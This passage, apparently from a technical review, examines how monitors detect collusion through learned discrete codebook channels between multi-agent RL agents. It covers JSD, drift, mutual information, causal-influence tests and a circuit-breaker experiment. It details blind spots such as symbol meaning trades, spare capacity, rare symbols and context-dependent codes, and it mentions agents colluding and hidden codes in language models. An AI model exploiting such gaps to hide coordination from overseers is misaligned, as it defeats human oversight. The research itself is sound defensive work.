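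The approximation is rough for windows this short. If the speaker uses all the symbols equally often, an exact calculation gives an average of 0.19 nats, so the formula understates the noise. Karasan and Hekimoğlu require an expected count of at least five for every symbol, but 50 messages spread over 32 symbols give an expected count of only 1.6. A window would need at least 160 messages to meet this requirement, and more if some symbols are rare. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400.

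They also checked the formula by simulating 10,000 pairs of samples with ten categories. The average JSD was 0.0023 nats, as they predicted. They give the sample size as 500, but the formula predicts 0.0045 for that size and 0.0023 for samples of 1,000, so the stated size is probably a mistake.

Longer windows reduce the noise. With 32 symbols, about 775 messages per window bring the expected JSD from noise down to 0.01 nats. But the monitor has to wait longer, and a change that lasts only 50 messages is diluted by the unchanged messages in the same window. Merging symbols before counting also reduces the noise. Sorting the 32 symbols into eight groups lowers the expected JSD from noise to 0.035 nats with 50 messages per window, but hides any change within a group.

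Small real changes are hard to detect even with a well-set threshold. Richter and colleagues prove that ln(1/ε)/JSD samples are enough to tell which of two known distributions produced them, with an error rate of at most ε. For a true divergence of 0.01 nats and an error rate of 5%, that is about 300 messages. The task is harder for a monitor that has to estimate both distributions from the log. With 32 symbols and 300 messages per window, noise alone adds an average of about 0.026 nats to the estimated divergence, more than twice the true value.

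A permutation test avoids the chi-squared approximation. The monitor pools the messages from both windows, shuffles them, splits them into two new windows and computes the JSD. Repeating this 1,000 times gives 1,000 JSD values produced by chance alone, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the real value is higher than, say, 95% of them. At that threshold, about one window in twenty will still raise a false alarm, so a monitor that checks hundreds of windows needs a stricter one.

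Both methods assume that messages are independent, but messages from the same episode rarely are. Suppose each episode has one target and lasts 25 steps, and the speaker names the target's colour at every step. A window of 50 messages then contains only two independent choices of colour. With three equally likely colours, the JSD between two such windows reaches its maximum 22% of the time because the windows happen to share no target colour. The monitor should shuffle whole episodes instead of single messages.

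Liu's video study may have had this problem. Its data set had at most ten videos per category. With the shares above, ten archery and ten marching videos would give a p-value of about 0.17, too high to be evidence of a difference. The published p-value is below 10⁻¹⁰, which would require more than 100 independent videos in each category, so the test probably counted the same videos many times.

### Real changes with innocent causes

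Even a change that is certainly real may be harmless, since learning can produce large changes. When a speaker that repeated a single symbol learns to name three colours with three symbols, as the operator wanted, the JSD between the old and new histograms is 0.32 nats, almost half the maximum.

New tasks also change the histogram. If red targets become more common, so does the symbol for red, although the code is the same. Agents in training also explore, taking some random actions to discover better ones. The software usually reduces this randomness over time, so symbols that the speaker had been sending only by accident become rarer. A codebook reset can even change the symbol counts without affecting what the listener receives. If two codebook entries trade places, the same vector now has a different number, but the listener looks up that number and gets the same vector as before.

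Most alarms will be false if collusion is rare. If one window in 1,000 contains collusion, and a test raises an alarm for 80% of those windows and 5% of the others, about 98% of its alarms will be false. An alarm is a good reason to check whether the task, the exploration rate or the codebook has changed, and to look at what the agents did.

Agents can also collude without changing the histogram. A speaker that guides the warehouse robot through the reserved aisle can use the same symbols for "left" and "right" about as often as before.

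### Codebook drift and transitions

The symbols in the log are only indices, so a histogram can't show whether the vectors behind them have moved. Liu therefore also tracks codebook drift, the average distance between each entry's current position and its position W steps earlier:

Δ_t = (1/K) Σ_k ‖e_k(t) − e_k(t − W)‖.

In the unit-square example, one training step moved entry 2 from (1, 0) to (0.96, 0.06), a distance of 0.072. The other three entries did not move, so the drift, averaged over all four, was 0.018. If the speaker kept using every symbol as often as before, the JSD would be zero, and only the drift would show that the listener's input had changed.

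Liu treats high drift with a stable Jensen-Shannon divergence as a sign that agents are moving hidden meanings around the codebook. Ordinary training can produce the same pattern, because the codebook loss keeps moving the entries. Resetting dead entries, which no agent uses, also raises the drift.

Codebook drift can be zero even when the speaker completely changes how it uses the symbols. If the operator freezes the codebook but keeps training the speaker, the speaker can start sending symbol 2 in situations where it used to send symbol 4. Drift is also less relevant if the listener has its own table of vectors, as in VQEL, because moving the speaker's codebook doesn't change what the listener looks up. And because drift is averaged over all the entries, it can hide a large movement in one of them. If one entry out of 32 moves by a full unit, the drift is only 0.03.

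Transition frequencies add the order of the symbols. If C_ij is the number of times symbol j comes directly after symbol i, the estimated transition probability is

T_ij = C_ij / Σ_j C_ij.

A speaker that alternates between symbols 1 and 2 has the same histogram as one that chooses between them by tossing a coin. Their transition tables differ, because the alternating speaker never repeats a symbol.

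But transitions depend on the task as well as the code. For a speaker that names one of three colours at every step, about 97% of symbols repeat the previous one if episodes last 25 steps, and about 87% if they last five. Shortening the episodes therefore changes the transition table even if the symbols keep the same meanings.

A table of pair counts can miss patterns longer than two symbols. Suppose a speaker sends two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. All four possible pairs of neighbouring bits are equally common, as they would be with coin tosses, yet the third bit is completely predictable from the first two. The monitor could count triples, but it would need far more data, because 32 symbols give 1,024 possible pairs and 32,768 possible triples.

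### Purity, observer accuracy and the base-rate trap

If the log includes the listener's actions, the monitor can check how closely they follow the symbols. The purity of a symbol s is the share of its uses that come before the most common action:

purity(s) = max_a P(a | s).

Observer accuracy is the share of actions that a separate classifier, the observer, predicts correctly from the symbols. Liu trains small neural networks as observers. If the observer sees one symbol at a time and always guesses the action that most often follows it, its accuracy is the average purity, weighted by how often each symbol occurs.

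Both measures work well when a listener always goes left after symbol 1 and right after symbol 2, and each symbol is sent half the time. Every symbol has a purity of 100%, and the observer's predictions are always correct. Without the symbols, they would be correct half the time.

Purity scores are misleading when the listener nearly always does the same thing. If an agent cooperates in 95% of rounds whatever it hears, every common symbol will have a purity of about 95%. An observer who ignores the symbols and always guesses "cooperate" will also be right 95% of the time. In Liu's 2026 experiment, for example, the most frequent symbol sequences listed all have a purity of 100%, but they all lead to cooperation.

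High accuracy can also hide an informative symbol. Suppose an agent defects in 50 of 1,000 rounds, and symbol 7 comes before 40 of the defections and 10 of the cooperative rounds.

| Observer | Accuracy | Defections found | Cooperation found | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "cooperate" | 95% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses "defect" after symbol 7 | 98% | 80% | 98.9% | 89.5% |

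Plain accuracy rises by only three points, although symbol 7 reveals most of the defections. Balanced accuracy, in the last column, counts both actions equally and shows the difference much better. Another remedy is to train a second observer without the symbols, using the monitor's other information about the situation. The difference between the two observers' accuracies is what the symbols add.

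Low accuracy is also ambiguous. The observer may be too simple or may have seen too few examples, or the listener may be combining the symbol with something the observer can't see.

### Mutual information with situations and actions

Mutual information accounts for the base rate automatically. For a symbol M and an action A it is

I(M;A) = H(A) − H(A|M),

a form that *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses to estimate how strongly messages and behaviour are related. An agent that cooperates 95% of the time whatever it hears has a mutual information of zero. In the table's example, the uncertainty about the action is 0.29 bits and symbol 7 removes 0.17 of them, or 59%.

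Dividing by H(A) is useful when one action is rare. An agent that cooperates in 0.3% of rounds has an action entropy of about 0.03 bits, so the mutual information between its actions and the symbols can't exceed that, even if a symbol predicts every round in which it cooperates.

The mutual information between symbols and situations measures how much the speaker's messages depend on what it sees. It is high when a speaker names colours accurately, even if the listener ignores the messages. But it can be low if the symbols depend on something the monitor didn't record. For example, if the monitor records only the target's colour and the speaker reports obstacles, the symbols will seem unrelated to the situation.

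Estimates of mutual information are too high in small samples, for the same reason that the JSD is above zero when nothing has changed. With K symbols, A possible actions, n messages and no real relationship between symbols and actions, the usual estimate averages about (K − 1)(A − 1)/(2n) nats. For 32 symbols, two actions and 50 messages, this is 0.31 nats, almost half the maximum. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) made agents send random messages in 1,000 test games and measured the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action. They got 0.001 nats with four messages and two actions, and 0.008 with six messages and four actions, close to the predicted 0.0015 and 0.0075. With ten messages and eight actions they got 0.016, about half the prediction.

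A larger sample doesn't help if the agents change while the monitor collects it. Suppose that early in training a speaker sends symbol 2 half the time and a listener in a different building independently goes left half the time, and that later in training neither ever happens. In a log with half its data from each period, the symbol and the move have 0.07 bits of mutual information because both occur only early in training.

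Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trend shared by two agents can look like influence between them. They used transfer entropy, a relative of mutual information that measures how much one agent's past improves predictions of another's next action, beyond what the other's own past allows. They paired agents from separate runs. These agents could not have influenced each other, but they all explored less as training went on. An ordinary permutation test found influence in 100% of pairs in one game and 99.95% in the other, instead of the intended 5%.

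Shuffling the data only within short blocks of training time brought these rates down to 5.25% and 5.50%, because each shuffled series kept the original's long-term trend. The test still found 82.5% of the artificial links added at one strength in the first game. Its false-positive rate rose to 9.8% when four agents learned together. These experiments used actions, but the same problem affects any two series that drift over time, including series of symbols.

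Mutual information can also miss a dependence that varies with the listener's situation. In the compass example, the listener's response to each symbol depends on which way it is facing. Across both directions, each symbol is followed by a right turn half the time, so I(M;A) is zero even though the listener relies on every message. A monitor that also knows which way the listener is facing can compute the mutual information separately for each direction and average the results, which gives 1 bit.

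*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one agent's past observations and actions help to predict another agent's next action, beyond what the other agent's own past already reveals. Among three small cooperative tasks, this measure was highest in one with a speaker and a listener. There, the speaker's past accounted for more than 15% of the uncertainty about the listener's action that remained after considering the listener's own past. A high value is expected in this task because the listener can learn its goal only from the speaker.

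### Testing influence by changing the message

All these measures are computed from records of what happened. If a speaker and a listener both see the target, the speaker may name its colour while the listener walks to it without using the message. The symbol then predicts the listener's move perfectly, but the listener would have made the same move after a different symbol.

Lowe and colleagues found a related pattern in trained agents. In each round of their game, two agents saw a new table of random payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted at the same time. Each agent's messages were clearly related to its own next action, with a mutual information of 0.19 nats in the smallest game and 0.54 in the largest. The agents appeared to be announcing their plans.

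The experimenters then trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it. The agents could no longer communicate, yet the mutual information between what an agent sent and what it did was about as high as before, at 0.20 and 0.60 nats. This happened because the same internal layers produced both the action and the message, so situations that led to different actions also tended to lead to different messages. When each agent had separate networks for actions and messages, the mutual information fell to 0.03 and 0.02 nats.

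To test whether messages had any effect, Lowe and colleagues kept everything else about the receiver's situation the same and changed only the message. Let π(a|o,m) be the probability that the listener takes action a when it observes o and receives message m. The monitor computes this for every possible message, along with the average π̄(a|o) over messages, using weights w(m) that add up to 1. The causal influence in that situation is

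Σ_m w(m) Σ_a π(a|o,m) ln[π(a|o,m) / π̄(a|o)],

and the monitor averages this over many situations. The result is zero if the message never changes the listener's choice. For the listener that sees the target for itself, the influence is zero although the correlation is perfect. For the compass listener, it is 1 bit although the overall correlation is zero.

In the random-payoff games, changing the message almost never mattered. The lowest possible value of the published influence scores is the logarithm of the number of messages, not zero. After subtracting this minimum, the average influence was 0.022 nats in the smallest game and less than 0.001 in the largest. Classifiers trained to predict an agent's action were hardly less accurate without its message, because the payoffs already provided most of the information the message could have added.

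*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey of the field, likewise treats causal influence as the better test of whether a receiver uses its messages. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, apply this test to language-model agents by replacing a message with one from a different problem.

A finite codebook makes this test much easier. With 32 symbols, the monitor can try every possible message in each situation, which is impossible with vectors of 64 real numbers. The replacements are also valid symbols that the listener has probably encountered before, whereas Lowe and colleagues warn against setting messages to zero, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful.

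The result depends on how the monitor weights the messages. If it weights each one by how likely the speaker was to send it in that exact situation, and the speaker always names the colour correctly, one symbol gets all the weight. The formula then returns zero, no matter how much the listener depends on the message. Weighting symbols equally or by their overall frequency avoids this.

To measure how a symbol affects the listener's next action, the monitor needs only a copy of the listener's network and a record of the listener's inputs and memory. Measuring effects that build up over several messages requires a simulator where the monitor can change a symbol and see what follows. The number of possible sequences also grows quickly with the number of messages. Ten messages from a codebook of 16 symbols can form about a trillion sequences, so the monitor can test only a sample.

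Influence alone doesn't distinguish collusion from useful cooperation, because the warehouse robot responds to its partner in both. But a monitor that knows the operator's rules can use the same experiment to look for harm. It can replay the moments before the robot entered the reserved aisle, replace the speaker's symbol with each of the others, and count how often the robot stays out. This would test a condition Rose and colleagues had to leave out of their definition of collusion, that the harm would not have happened without the message.

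## What a symbol means, and how a mapping can stay hidden

A monitor can count a symbol without knowing what it means. In *AI Mother Tongue*, Liu argues that discrete, identifiable codebook entries make a system easier to interpret, and compares the codebook to a dictionary that the agents share. But a codebook pairs each number with a vector instead of a definition. An observer may know that the speaker sent symbol 2 in 30% of its messages and that symbol 2 stands for the vector (1, 0), but not know whether it means a red target.

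Random messages can use more symbols and have higher entropy than meaningful ones, while being much less useful to the receiver. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which a sender sees a photograph and a receiver has to pick it out of ten. Each message consists of six symbols from a set of 64. Untrained agents used all 64 symbols, and their messages had an entropy of 14.3 bits, but the receiver was right only 13.6% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Trained agents used between 56% and 73% of the symbols, with entropies of 6.8 to 9.3 bits, and were right 71% to 80% of the time.

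### The two rules behind a symbol

A monitor can usefully define a symbol's meaning by the symbol mapping, a pair of rules that the agents learn. The speaker's rule, P(m | s), gives the probability of sending symbol m in situation s. The listener's rule, P(a | m, o), gives the probability of taking action a after symbol m when the listener observes o. In the task with three coloured landmarks, symbol 1 means "red" if the speaker sends it when the target is red and the listener then walks to the red landmark.

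The two rules don't have to match. Suppose the speaker uses symbols to name colours, but the listener ignores them. A monitor that logs only what the speaker sees would translate symbol 1 as "red", while one that logs only the listener's moves would find no meaning in it.

If 16 symbols stand for 16 equally common situations, there are about 21 trillion possible one-to-one codes, and they all produce the same histogram. Symbol frequencies help identify the code only when some situations are more common than others. If the target is red half the time and symbol 1 makes up half the traffic, "red" is a natural guess for symbol 1, just as a codebreaker guesses that the most common letter in an English cipher stands for E.

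### Reading symbols from situations and actions

Chen and colleagues mapped both rules for agents with four labels in a grid maze. Agents tended to send label 1 near a high-reward target and label 2 near a low-reward one. After receiving labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, agents were most likely to move down, up, right and left, respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that an agent near the valuable target in the upper left sends label 1 to guide others up or left. But left was the most likely move after label 3, not label 1, so their data support only the "up" part of this conclusion.

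Even that half could be a coincidence. If agents usually receive label 1 when they are below the target, they might move up whatever the label. An experimenter could test this by replacing label 1 with label 0 and checking whether the listeners go down instead. Chen and colleagues offer their maps as illustrations and report no such test.

Farooq and Iqbal clustered their 16 symbols and named the groups. Symbols 1 to 4 are mostly about discovering targets, 5 to 8 about avoiding obstacles, 9 to 12 are requests for coordination, and 13 to 16 are status updates. The numbers in a learned codebook are arbitrary, so they probably renumbered the symbols after clustering. The symbols have an entropy of 3.1 bits, and four group names can carry at most 2 bits, so the names leave out at least 1.1 bits per symbol. Farooq and Iqbal give no error rate for the groups and do not report testing whether receivers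 of an "obstacle" symbol avoid an obstacle.

Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, automate this kind of reading. Their algorithm needs a log that pairs each message with a list of facts about what the sender was describing. It then works in four steps:

1. Count how often each string of symbols occurs together with each set of facts.
2. Select the string and set of facts with the highest mutual information.
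3. Remove that pair from the log wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat with what is left.

In a game about coloured shapes, the algorithm matched symbol 32 to "circle" and symbol 7 sent twice in a row to "not blue". Nobody has a correct dictionary for an invented code, so Boldt and Mortensen tested the algorithm on artificial languages whose dictionaries they had written, and it did better than the alternatives. It also produced sensible results for English, such as linking the ending "ed" to the past tense. Its accuracy fell most when the log was small, when strings of symbols overlapped, and when one string expressed several facts at once.

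They then applied it to five emergent codes. The meaningful strings averaged between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols, so a monitor that counts single symbols may be counting letters instead of words. The method also recovers only the speaker's rule, because the log doesn't record what the listener did.

### Comparing codes with human language

An older line of work asks whether agents divide up the world as people do. In 2022, Tucker and colleagues compared colour naming in 110 human languages with the colour categories of their agents, matching each language to the most similar agent. They needed the penalty on complex messages, which makes agents merge neighbouring colours, to find similar agents for every language. Distances between the agents' message vectors also followed distances between the colours (r² of 0.97, compared with 0.76 for one-hot messages). An observer who knows what a few symbols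 mean could therefore guess that a nearby symbol names a similar colour.

The experimenters can reliably work out the speaker's rule because they can show the speaker every colour on the chart and note the symbol. This would be much harder for a speaker that reports plans or mixtures of goals and obstacles, since nobody has a complete chart of those. Picking the best match for each language also doesn't show how familiar a typical agent's categories would look.

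Levy and colleagues tried to translate whole messages into English. They trained a translation system on the agents' messages and a separate collection of photo captions, without matching messages to captions. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference text. Translated messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and Chinese captions translated in the same way scored 5.7. The CLIP score estimates how well a text fits an image. Translations from the best game scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for captions written by people. Some translations mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph, such as a mouse.

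A translation can describe the photograph fairly well but omit the information the receiver uses to choose it. In one of the games, all ten photographs belong to the same category, such as giraffes. The word "giraffe" fits every candidate, so it can't help the receiver choose. Yet translations from this game scored 7.4 on BLEU, higher than those from two of the other three games. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents relied on details such as camera angle, background or object size, which captions often leave out. For future work, they suggest translating the English back into symbols and testing how well the receiver understands them.

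Levy and colleagues also found that when they trained agents again from different random starting points, the translation scores for the same photographs were uncorrelated. They conclude that each pair of agents develops its own protocol. An auditor would therefore have to build a new dictionary for each trained system.

Designers can avoid much of this work by teaching the agents a language. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that describes what an agent sees in simple terms, such as whether a prey is to the north or the south. The agents learned to produce and interpret these descriptions while they learned the task, and did better than agents with emergent messages. According to Toquebiau and colleagues, methods that only tie an emergent code to language during training still produce messages that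 are hard to interpret. But to teach agents a language, someone has to decide in advance what is worth saying and write the program. A monitor still needs to check what listeners do when a teammate reports a prey to the north.

Language-model agents can invent codes too. In a game from *GlossoGen* (2026), one agent reports an environmental failure and another replies with a procedure in a compact code. A separate language model labels the messages. Its instructions include a grammar for that code, the preceding conversation, and a warning not to assume a fixed word order. One label is for messages in which an agent asks what a symbol means, such as "14?", so the code isn't always clear to the agents who use it.

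### Symbol-mapping obfuscation

Liu warns that agents may develop "symbol-mapping obfuscation" even with a limited vocabulary. The term applies when messages guide the agents' behaviour but an observer can't recover the mapping from the statistics it monitors. If two mappings lead to different behaviour but produce the same statistics in the monitor's log, the monitor can't tell them apart, even with more data or a better alarm threshold. Whether a code is obfuscated therefore depends on which statistics the monitor computes. For example, a code that is hidden from a monitor that only counts symbols can become obvious if the monitor also logs actions.

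Codebook drift moves the symbols' vectors but can leave their meanings unchanged. For example, if the speaker still sends symbol 1 for red and the listener still walks to the red landmark, symbol 1 still means "red", however far its vector has moved.

Synonyms, different symbols for the same thing, are common. In the five codes that Boldt and Mortensen analysed, the entropy of the expressions for a given meaning was between 1.0 and 3.0 bits, equivalent to about two to eight equally common expressions. The entropy of the meanings for a given expression was lower, at 0.6 to 1.6 bits. Boldt and Mortensen explain that training penalises ambiguity, because it leads to mistakes, but doesn't penalise extra expressions. With enough data, synonyms are easy to find, because they occur in the same situations and lead to the same actions.

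The meaning of some symbols depends on context. In the compass example, the listener turns right or left after "east" depending on which way it is facing. The meaning of such a symbol is hidden only from an observer who doesn't know the context.

Steganography requires a cover, an ordinary meaning that a reader accepts while a second meaning goes unnoticed. A symbol from a learned codebook starts with no public meaning, so it has no cover. It could gain a cover if an observer labelled it "status update" and stopped investigating.

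### When two symbols trade meanings

Suppose a speaker sends symbol 1 for "left" and symbol 2 for "right", each half the time, and the listener always obeys. Later in training, both agents switch to using 1 for "right" and 2 for "left".

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of symbol 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Entropy of the symbols | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Purity of each symbol | 100% | 100% |
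| Mutual information between symbol and action | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of an observer trained before the trade | 100% | 0% |

The JSD between the two symbol histograms is zero. Mutual information doesn't change either, because it measures how strongly symbols and actions are associated, regardless of which symbol goes with which action.

The monitor can detect the trade by counting pairs. Before the trade, half the pairs are symbol 1 with left and half are symbol 2 with right. After it, half are symbol 1 with right and half are symbol 2 with left. The two periods have no pair in common, so the JSD between them is at its maximum of 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

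When two symbols used at different frequencies trade meanings, the symbol histogram changes a little. Suppose a speaker names red, green and blue 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and the symbols for red and green trade meanings. The JSD between the symbol distributions before and after the trade is 0.04 bits, while the JSD between the distributions of symbol-color pairs is 0.8 bits.

An observer network trained before the trade would also detect it, but only if it stops learning. The observers in Liu's monitor learn from the latest message in each round that selects them, so their accuracy would drop after the trade and then recover. Keeping a frozen copy of an old observer solves this problem with little overhead.

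To count pairs, the monitor has to log actions and match each one to the right message. It also needs more data. With 32 symbols and five moves, there are 160 possible pairs, so keeping the JSD from sampling noise down to 0.01 nats takes about 4,000 messages per window, compared with 775 for symbols alone. The pairs also change when the listener simply gets better at its task, which causes more false alarms.

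The trade leaves the agents' reward unchanged, but it makes the monitor's old dictionary wrong. Sun and colleagues prevent such trades by freezing the speaker after training, so that the meaning of a symbol can't drift. A frozen speaker can't adapt if the task changes, however.

### Spare capacity

Spare capacity is the part of a message's capacity that the visible decision doesn't need. In Liu's experiment, agents send pairs of symbols from a codebook of 32 and choose between two actions. There are 1,024 possible pairs, so each message can carry ten bits, but the choice of action needs only one.

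Suppose a listener goes left after 512 of these messages and right after the other 512, and the speaker uses all of them equally often. Every message has a purity of 100%, an observer can predict every move from the message, and the mutual information between message and move is 1 bit, the maximum for two moves. The entropy of the messages is 10 bits, so 9 bits remain unexplained even though the code looks fully transparent by these measures. The choice among the 512 messages for "left" could be random, depend on something else the speaker sees, or affect what the listener does much later.

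It is often hard to work out how much capacity a task needs. In the photograph game, six symbols can carry 36 bits, and picking one of ten photographs takes only 3.3. The trained agents' messages had entropies of 6.8 to 9.3 bits, but not all of the excess over 3.3 bits is spare. The sender doesn't see the other nine photographs, so it has to describe its own well enough to distinguish it from any others the receiver might see.

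The simplest way to limit spare capacity is to use a smaller codebook. In Chen and colleagues' predator-prey task, one-bit messages were nearly enough, so a codebook of 32 labels would give the agents up to four extra bits per message, which they hardly need. But a codebook that is too small lowers the reward. With fewer symbols, each symbol must also cover more situations, which can make it harder to interpret.

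A monitor can also test whether apparent synonyms are equivalent. It replaces each message for "left" with another message for "left", chosen at random, and lets the agents continue. If their later behaviour changes, the messages were not equivalent. The test requires a simulator and long runs, because the effect may appear many steps after the message. It is risky in a live system, where the replacement could remove useful detail, such as a warning.

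### Symbols with too few examples

If a symbol occurs once in 1,000 messages, a log of 10,000 messages contains about ten examples. Suppose the listener went left after all ten. The true share of exceptions could still be substantial. If n independent uses were all followed by the same action, the 95% upper limit on the share of exceptions is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 26% for ten uses. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 uses, or 300,000 messages.

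Researchers describing a code often discard its rare messages. Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, look for positions in a message that always hold the same symbol when an image has a certain property. They generated 100 images for each combination of two shapes and their relative position. If a speaker described the same combination in several ways, they kept only messages that made up at least 15% of that combination's total and treated the rest as outliers. This is reasonable for learning how the speaker usually describes an image, but a monitor that did the same would ignore a message sent for 14 of the 100 images. Liu also describes rarely used symbol sequences as a grey area that the monitor may not cover.

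Collecting a longer log helps only if the code stays the same throughout. Experiments are faster. A monitor with a copy of the listener can learn how it responds to the rare symbol by testing that symbol in thousands of recorded situations. To learn when the speaker sends the symbol, the monitor has to run a copy of the speaker through many simulated situations, and it may still miss the unusual ones in which the symbol occurs.

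An operator could also remove the uncertainty by deleting rare symbols from the codebook, but a symbol may be rare because agents use it to report emergencies.

### Efficient codes and missing context

A code can use nearly all its capacity and still be hard to read. RAVEN's symbols have an entropy of 1.94 bits out of a possible 2. They work well because, as Sun and colleagues write, one symbol can mean "go left" in one receiver's context and "go right" in another.

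Whether this makes a code hard to read depends on which rule varies with context, the speaker's or the listener's. In the compass example, the speaker always sends the same symbol when the target is in the east, and only the listener's response varies, so a monitor that logs what the speaker sees can translate the symbol.

The speaker who reports a number from 0 to 15 by its remainder after division by 4 is harder to understand, because a monitor that lacks the listener's knowledge is left with four possible numbers for each symbol. With one symbol per number, the monitor could read every message without that knowledge, but the codebook would need 16 entries instead of four. If the four symbols stood for the ranges 0–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15, the monitor would know roughly how large the number was. But a listener who knows only that the number is between 6 and 9 would then have to guess between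 6 and 7, or between 8 and 9.

Efficient codes can still be well documented. In offline RAVEN, the designers choose which types of observation share a symbol, so they have a table of what each symbol stands for on the speaker's side. In the tasks with a speaker and coloured landmarks, the types are the three target colours. The same symbols also work for several listeners. Agents trained with one listener lost at most 0.22 points of return when Sun and colleagues added up to five more listeners. The online version learns its symbols by gradient and has no table of what they stand for.

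If there is no table, the monitor can log the receiver's context along with its actions. With four symbols, five moves and 12 types of context, there are 240 combinations to count. With 32 symbols there are 1,920, and the monitor would need about 48,000 messages per window to keep the JSD caused by sampling noise down to 0.01 nats.

The monitor also has to decide which parts of the context to log. Sun and colleagues measure how strongly each feature of the receiver's observation affects the differences between the receiver's action values, and give more weight to features with a larger effect. An auditor could use the same calculation to choose what to log, but would need good estimates of the action values. The context can also include the receiver's memory. In the online version of RAVEN, this memory is a vector of 64 real numbers, so a full log would contain the kind of data the codebook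 was supposed to replace.

Experiments on the receiver can provide some evidence of what symbols mean, even without a complete theory of the receiver's context. When Sun and colleagues removed all incoming messages, the return of offline RAVEN fell by 6.44 points with three agents in a ring and by 4.64 points with four. The return of SLIM, another method limited to four symbols, fell by only 1.17 and 0.49 points. RAVEN's receivers relied on the symbols, but removing every message can't show what any one symbol means.

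To test a meaning, the monitor has to predict how the listener would respond to a different symbol. In the compass example, it might predict that a listener facing north will turn left if it receives "west" instead of "east". Testing four symbols in 12 contexts takes 48 such predictions, each repeated over many recorded situations.

### Hiding and by-products of training

None of the causes described so far requires pressure to hide. Synonyms appear because training doesn't penalise them. A symbol's meaning depends on context because this saves bandwidth, and each pair of agents has its own code because each pair starts from different random numbers. Training favours hiding only if agents get less reward when someone else understands them, as in the game where Alice and Bob lost reward whenever Eve reconstructed their message. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025)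 found that hidden codes can also arise unintentionally in language models when training rewards the wrong thing.

The logs from these cases can look the same, so an auditor has to compare training conditions. One group of agents could train with a penalty based on the monitor's score and another without it. The auditor would then train a new observer on each group's symbols and actions. If the penalized group's symbols are harder to read, the penalty is the likely cause. Each condition needs many training runs, because the code differs from run to run. The new observers must play no part in training the agents, or the agents could adapt to them as well.

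The right response depends on why the code is hard to read. If this is a by-product of training, an operator can penalise complexity or teach the agents a language. If the monitor's penalty is the cause, the operator can remove the monitor's score from the reward. The agents then have no incentive to adapt to the monitor, but the monitor also can't discourage collusion during training.

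## The direct test: monitoring a codebook channel in a repeated game

The most direct experiment on monitoring a codebook channel comes from two papers by Liu. In *AI Mother Tongue* (2025), Liu trained two agents to exchange symbols while they played a repeated game. The second paper, from March 2026, added a monitor that penalises the agents when they earn a high reward but their symbols don't let it predict their actions. Liu concludes that monitoring changes the form collusion takes rather than eliminating it. The published numbers don't support this conclusion, mainly because the agents could earn the highest possible reward without communicating.

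### The game

Agents A and B play a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and their rewards depend on whether a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, is even or odd. The table shows the two agents' combined rewards under the 2025 payoffs.

| Moves | Even digit | Odd digit |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
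| One cooperates, one defects | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 5 = 3 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The individual rewards here roughly follow this pattern, but Liu trains both agents on the sum of their rewards, so neither gains from exploiting the other.

In each round, A sends B a short sequence of symbols from the codebook, and B answers with a sequence of its own. An agent's sequence also determines its move. The agent cooperates if the first symbol's number is below K/2 and defects otherwise. With K = 32 and symbols numbered from 0, an agent cooperates if its sequence starts with any symbol from 0 to 15.

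In the 2025 experiment, the joint reward levelled off after about 200 of 10,000 rounds. In the first 100 rounds, the agents tried some sequences that meant "defect". In the next 100, they used many sequences that meant "cooperate", and after that they mostly used a single one. Liu also tried an older method that gives agents extra incentives to send informative messages and respond to them. The reward settled after about 9,000 rounds without these incentives and still hadn't settled after 10,000 with them.

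Liu takes this as evidence that agents with a codebook learn to communicate without artificial incentives. But the training includes extra terms, one of which teaches the agents to interpret each other's intentions. That term is also an incentive to communicate, although it doesn't come from the game's reward.

### The monitor

The 2026 study uses a codebook of 32 vectors with 64 numbers each, and the messages it lists are pairs of symbols. Liu compares three conditions, with five training runs of 1,500 rounds each:

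- **No monitor.** The agents train as before.
- **Fixed monitor.** One observer learns to predict B's action from A's symbols. The alarm thresholds don't change.
- **Full system.** Liu calls this the Dynamic Representational Circuit Breaker. It has eight observers and uses three of them, chosen at random, in each round. Every 100 rounds it replaces one observer with an untrained one, so that the agents can't adapt to the weaknesses of any particular observer.

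The full system also tracks the Jensen-Shannon divergence and codebook drift, but its penalties depend on a single collusion score:

score = joint reward / (observer accuracy + 0.1).

The score, smoothed across rounds with a moving average, is high when the agents earn a lot and the observers predict B's actions badly. Liu treats this combination as the signature of hidden collusion. When the score passes certain thresholds, the system subtracts a penalty from the agents' training signal, cuts their reward to 0.1 for 15 rounds, or randomises the codebook and clears the optimiser's memory of earlier updates.

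The next table gives the average joint reward over the last 300 rounds. The strictest setting is a version with much lower thresholds.

| Condition | Joint reward | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 9.007 | 0.054 |
| Fixed monitor | 9.037 | 0.025 |
| Full system | 8.996 | 0.087 |
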